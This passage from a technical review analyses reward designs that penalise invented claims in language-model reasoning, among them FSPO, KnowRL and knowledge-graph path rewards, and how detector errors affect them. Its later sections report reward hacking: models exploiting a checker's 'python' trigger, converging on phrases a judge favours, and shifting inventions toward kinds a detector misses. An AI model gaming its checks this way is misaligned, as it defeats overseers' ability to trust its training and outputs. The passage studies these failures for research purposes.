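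That could encourage padding with true but useless statements, which FaithRL's designers had to penalise. FSPO has no such penalty, although Li and Ng report that its responses were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO. They also argue that judged sentences always provide a training signal, even when the answer is wrong. This fails if every rollout earns the same reward, because A and |A| are then both zero.

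The detector is HHEM-2.1, which FaithRL also uses. Li and Ng trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and about 8,000 mathematics problems, using the mathematics problems for ordinary training on answers. The table gives percentages before and after training. TruthfulQA and HalluQA measure truthfulness, HaluEval-QA tests whether a model can identify the correct one of two answers, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

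| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Some of these gains may come from learning the answer format rather than from the sentence scores. Guessing on HaluEval-QA should give 50%, but two of the untrained models scored below 40%, and another model in the study scored 11.6%. Scores that low suggest that many responses contained no usable answer.

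In a better comparison, which trained the same base model in different ways, FSPO finished ahead of answer-only GRPO on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. It also beat a version that added the sentence scores to the reward but left the advantages alone. Li and Ng ran this comparison on one model and show the results only as training curves. FSPO's chains also had higher factuality scores than GRPO's, but FSPO trains a model to raise a factuality score, and the study did not independently count invented claims.

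### Splitting the chain into atomic facts

A sentence can contain several claims, some true and some false. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, therefore have GPT-4o-mini break the chain into atomic facts, which are single short claims, and compare each with relevant text from Wikipedia. The reward has three parts:

- Format: +1 if valid, −1 if not
- Answer: +2 if right, +1 for declining to answer, −1 if wrong
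- Facts: supported facts / all facts in the chain, or 0 if the chain contains none

The break-even confidence for answering is about 67%, since a right answer gains 1 point over declining and a wrong one loses 2.

A fact that Wikipedia neither confirms nor refutes counts as unsupported, the same as a refuted one. This penalises the invented birthplace, which FSPO does not, but it penalises a true birthplace missing from the retrieved text just as much. As with averaged step scores, a model can score higher by stating only its safest facts. Chains became much shorter during training. Ren and colleagues interpret this as the model learning where its knowledge ends, but the incentive to state fewer facts would also shorten them.

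The questions came from three public collections. GPT-4o picked out at most two entities per question, and the researchers matched these to Wikipedia articles from November 2023. GPT-4o also rejected questions that a fixed source cannot settle, such as who is in charge of Libya now.

On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, training reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's share of wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7%. The share of questions it declined to answer rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. It answered five questions correctly both before and after training, so the drop in wrong answers came from declining more often.

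The next table shows how each part of the reward affected the same model. Each cell gives the percentage of wrong answers, then the percentage of questions the model declined to answer.

| Reward | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0 / 24.0 | 74.3 / 20.0 |
| Format and facts | 80.7 / 17.3 | 75.3 / 17.3 |
| Format and answer | 60.7 / 37.3 | 41.0 / 55.0 |
| All three | 57.7 / 40.7 | 58.3 / 35.0 |
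| All three, but −1 for declining | 78.7 / 20.3 | 84.3 / 8.7 |

Scoring the facts without scoring the answer made wrong answers more common. Nearly all of the improvement came from scoring the answer, especially from the point for declining. Adding the fact score removed nine more wrong answers out of 300 on SimpleQA but added 52 wrong answers on the Chinese test. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the evaluator raised wrong answers on SimpleQA from 57.7% to 64.3%, a larger change than adding the fact score made on that test.

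A later evaluation with five responses per question supports the same interpretation. KnowRL produced 48.3% wrong answers on SimpleQA, compared with 50.7% for the three-valued TruthRL reward, which does not score the chain of thought.

Neither FSPO nor KnowRL tests its penalty for false claims separately. *MeasHalu* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests the removal of a "fabrication penalty" by itself, in a system that extracts measurements from scientific papers. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the extraction score fell from 0.812 to 0.779. But the penalty applies when a parser cannot read the extracted text as a quantity, so an invented "15 kg" would pass. Removing another part of the reward, which compares the output with human labels, lowered the score further, to 0.735.

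### Penalising only contradictions

A designer can also leave unconfirmed claims unpenalised. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives a response a reward of 0 if it contradicts the retrieved documents anywhere and 1 otherwise. Qwen3-32B reads the response and the documents together and gives a single verdict.

| Method | Supported claim | Unconfirmed claim | Contradicted claim |
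|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO | +1 in the average | 0 in the average | −1 in the average |
| KnowRL | Raises the share of supported facts | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Single verdict | No effect | No effect | The whole response scores 0 |

In long answers, the single verdict cut the share of false claims from 76.2% to 45.8%, while a reward based on the percentage of supported claims cut it only to 51.7%. Scores on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, fell by 1.4% with the single verdict and by 22.8% with the percentage reward. The trained models made nearly as many correct claims as before, so they hadn't simply become vaguer.

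The comparison changes several things at once, including how the verifier reads the response, so it does not show that tolerating unconfirmed claims caused the difference. The rule also depends on the search, because a model can invent claims without penalty if the retrieved documents don't cover the topic. The researchers discarded questions with fewer than three retrieved documents, which removes some of these cases from training but not from later use.

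### Paying for a reference path

Some designers reward the chain for matching a known good path and do not penalise inventions at all. In Explore-on-Graph, the model receives a question and part of a knowledge graph. It learns first from worked examples and then from GRPO, with this reward in the last stage:

reward = F1 score of the answer + α × (reference edges found in the chain / all reference edges)

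An edge of a knowledge graph has a subject, a relation and an object. The program counts an edge as found if the names of all three appear anywhere in the chain. They need not appear together, and the sentences that contain them may be false. The relation must be worded as it is in the graph, so a chain in plain English can miss points that a chain copying the graph's labels would earn.

Most of the question sets have no reference paths, so Yan and colleagues construct these paths by searching for every path up to a set length between the entities in the question and the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then removes paths that do not fit the question. A path that relies on a fact missing from the graph cannot become a reference.

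Stephen and Jha adapt Kansal and Jha's path reward so that a wrong answer no longer earns any of it. For a right answer, the formula is

path reward = min((0.8 × coverage + bonus) × repetition factor, 0.8)

Coverage is the share of the path's concepts that the chain names, and the bonus is 0.3 for naming at least two. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with a further deduction for very long responses.

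Suppose the running example also had edges 0–3 and 2–3, so that nodes 0 and 2 were connected through node 3 as well as node 1. The path 0, 3, 2 would then be correct but different from the reference path 0, 1, 2. The table shows the scores of several responses to question A when each node counts as one concept.

| Chain | Answer | Explore-on-Graph | Stephen and Jha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 and 1–2 are edges | Yes | 1 + α | 1.8 |
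| 0–3 and 2–3 are edges | Yes | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0–2 is an edge, bypassing node 1 | Yes | 1 + α | 1.8 |
| 0–2 is an edge | Yes | 1 | 1.8 |
| No edges join nodes 0, 1 and 2 | No | α | −1 |

Under Explore-on-Graph, the valid path through node 3 loses α points, while an invented edge loses nothing as long as the chain also mentions node 1. If only one of four correct answers in a group takes the route through node 3, its advantage is −1.73, so training discourages it. Stephen and Jha's reward doesn't penalise this alternative path, but only because the reward depends so little on the path. All their reinforcement learning questions had paths of two edges, which contain three concepts, and two of those concepts are enough to reach the cap of 0.8.

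The path reward still helped Explore-on-Graph, raising F1 in the ablation from 70.8 to 73.9 on CWQ and from 77.3 to 81.3 on WebQSP. (The main results for CWQ are exactly four points higher than those in the ablation, and the paper does not explain why.) On these tests, the benefit of matching the reference outweighed any harm from discouraging other valid paths.

Yan and colleagues also tried a reward based on graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another. It penalises extra edges in a chain, whether they are invented or belong to another valid path. On CWQ it gave F1 scores between 67.1 and 69.7, lower than with no path reward. On WebQSP it helped, but less than simple matching did. Yan and colleagues think the measure was too lenient about the exact path. Penalising edges from other valid paths could be another reason.

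Neither study counts invented claims. When Yan and colleagues measured how many edges a model explored, they counted only valid ones. One of their published chains also shows why a matched path may not be real reasoning. Answering the question about Sudan, the model wrote "My reasoning must lead to Sudan", although the prompt does not supply the answer. The model may have learned this from the worked examples, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had the answers when it wrote those examples.

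Stephen and Jha built their graph from a single neuroscience textbook. Two models checked the first 8,000 extracted facts and rejected 1,843, or 23%, so a graph extracted from text can itself contain invented facts. On questions that needed three to five facts, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 87.3% after worked examples and to 89.5% after reinforcement learning. No run used the answer reward alone, so the path reward's share of the last 2.2 points is unknown. Stephen and Jha present one chain as a close match for a path from local interneurons through the cerebellum to voluntary movement, but the printed chain mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum.

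### What false alarms cost

A detector makes a false alarm when it flags a sound sentence. If it does this for 5% of sound sentences, independently, the chance that a sound chain of 40 sentences gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.95^40 = 0.87

| False alarms per sound sentence | Chain of 10 sentences | Chain of 40 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% |

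Penalising the whole response for any flag resists padding when the check is exact. But with an imperfect detector, if four chains in five are sound and each of the rest contains one invention that the detector catches 80% of the time, about 78% of the penalties fall on sound chains.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is realistic. Nie and colleagues measured 86% precision and 83% recall for HHEM-2.1. If those figures describe how well it detects unfaithful sentences, and 21% of sentences are unfaithful, its false-alarm rate is about 3.6%. A sound 40-sentence chain would then get at least one false flag 77% of the time.

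Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors, mostly in checks of final answers. If the errors are random, they shrink the average training signal by a simple factor:

signal = 1 − share of bad responses accepted − share of good responses rejected

In the example with 5% false alarms, the penalty rejects 87% of sound chains and accepts 3% of chains with an invention, which leaves about a tenth of the signal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not fix this. In a third of groups of eight sound chains, the detector would flag all eight and the model would learn nothing. If only one chain went unflagged, it would get an advantage of +2.65 by chance.

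Averaging the flags over the chain loses only slightly less information. One invention adds 0.75 flags on average, while the number of false alarms in a sound 40-sentence chain has a standard deviation of about 1.4. FSPO's adjustment limits the effect of false alarms better, because each one reverses the advantage of a single sentence and affects the others only through the average.

Chen and colleagues show that a penalty on the whole response can work with an imperfect detector. Their method judges each response once, so errors do not accumulate sentence by sentence, and it does not penalise claims that the documents merely fail to confirm. Designers of such a penalty should measure false alarms on whole responses of the length the model writes.

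False alarms are also correlated in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on rollouts for the same question, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. If the evidence omits a fact, the detector may flag every rollout that mentions it. The penalties cancel if all the rollouts mention the fact, but if only some do, the model learns to avoid a true statement.

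### What missed inventions teach

An invented claim that the detector misses receives the same reward as a true one, and training can make such claims more common. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested the effect of random errors by corrupting the test results while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs. Gupta and Joshi report that, with the signal reduced to 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6% when most accepted faulty ones. Without errors it solved 20.8%. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found a similar pattern in another GRPO experiment. Rejecting 10% of right answers lowered the average score from 48.4 to 47.8, while accepting 10% of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8.

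Those differences are small because a model can learn to trigger consistent errors but not random ones. In one experiment in the survey, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not have this effect. In another experiment, a language model acting as judge tended to approve standard opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

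Step scores have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained a model with GRPO against a process reward model and then rephrased the model's responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the reward gain, which means much of the gain had come from wording.

Training will probably shift invented claims from the kinds a detector catches to the kinds it misses. Suppose 100 chains contain 20 invented dates and 20 invented relations, and the detector catches 90% of the dates but 10% of the relations. It flags 20 claims. If training eliminates the invented dates while the invented relations double, the detector flags 4. The measured rate has fallen by 80%, but the chains still contain 40 invented claims.

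Error rates measured before training can also go out of date. One checker in the survey rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. People therefore need to label samples of the current model's chains throughout training, including chains that the detector passed. A panel of other models is a poor substitute because their mistakes overlap. By one estimate in the survey, nine leading models used as judges provide only about two independent votes.
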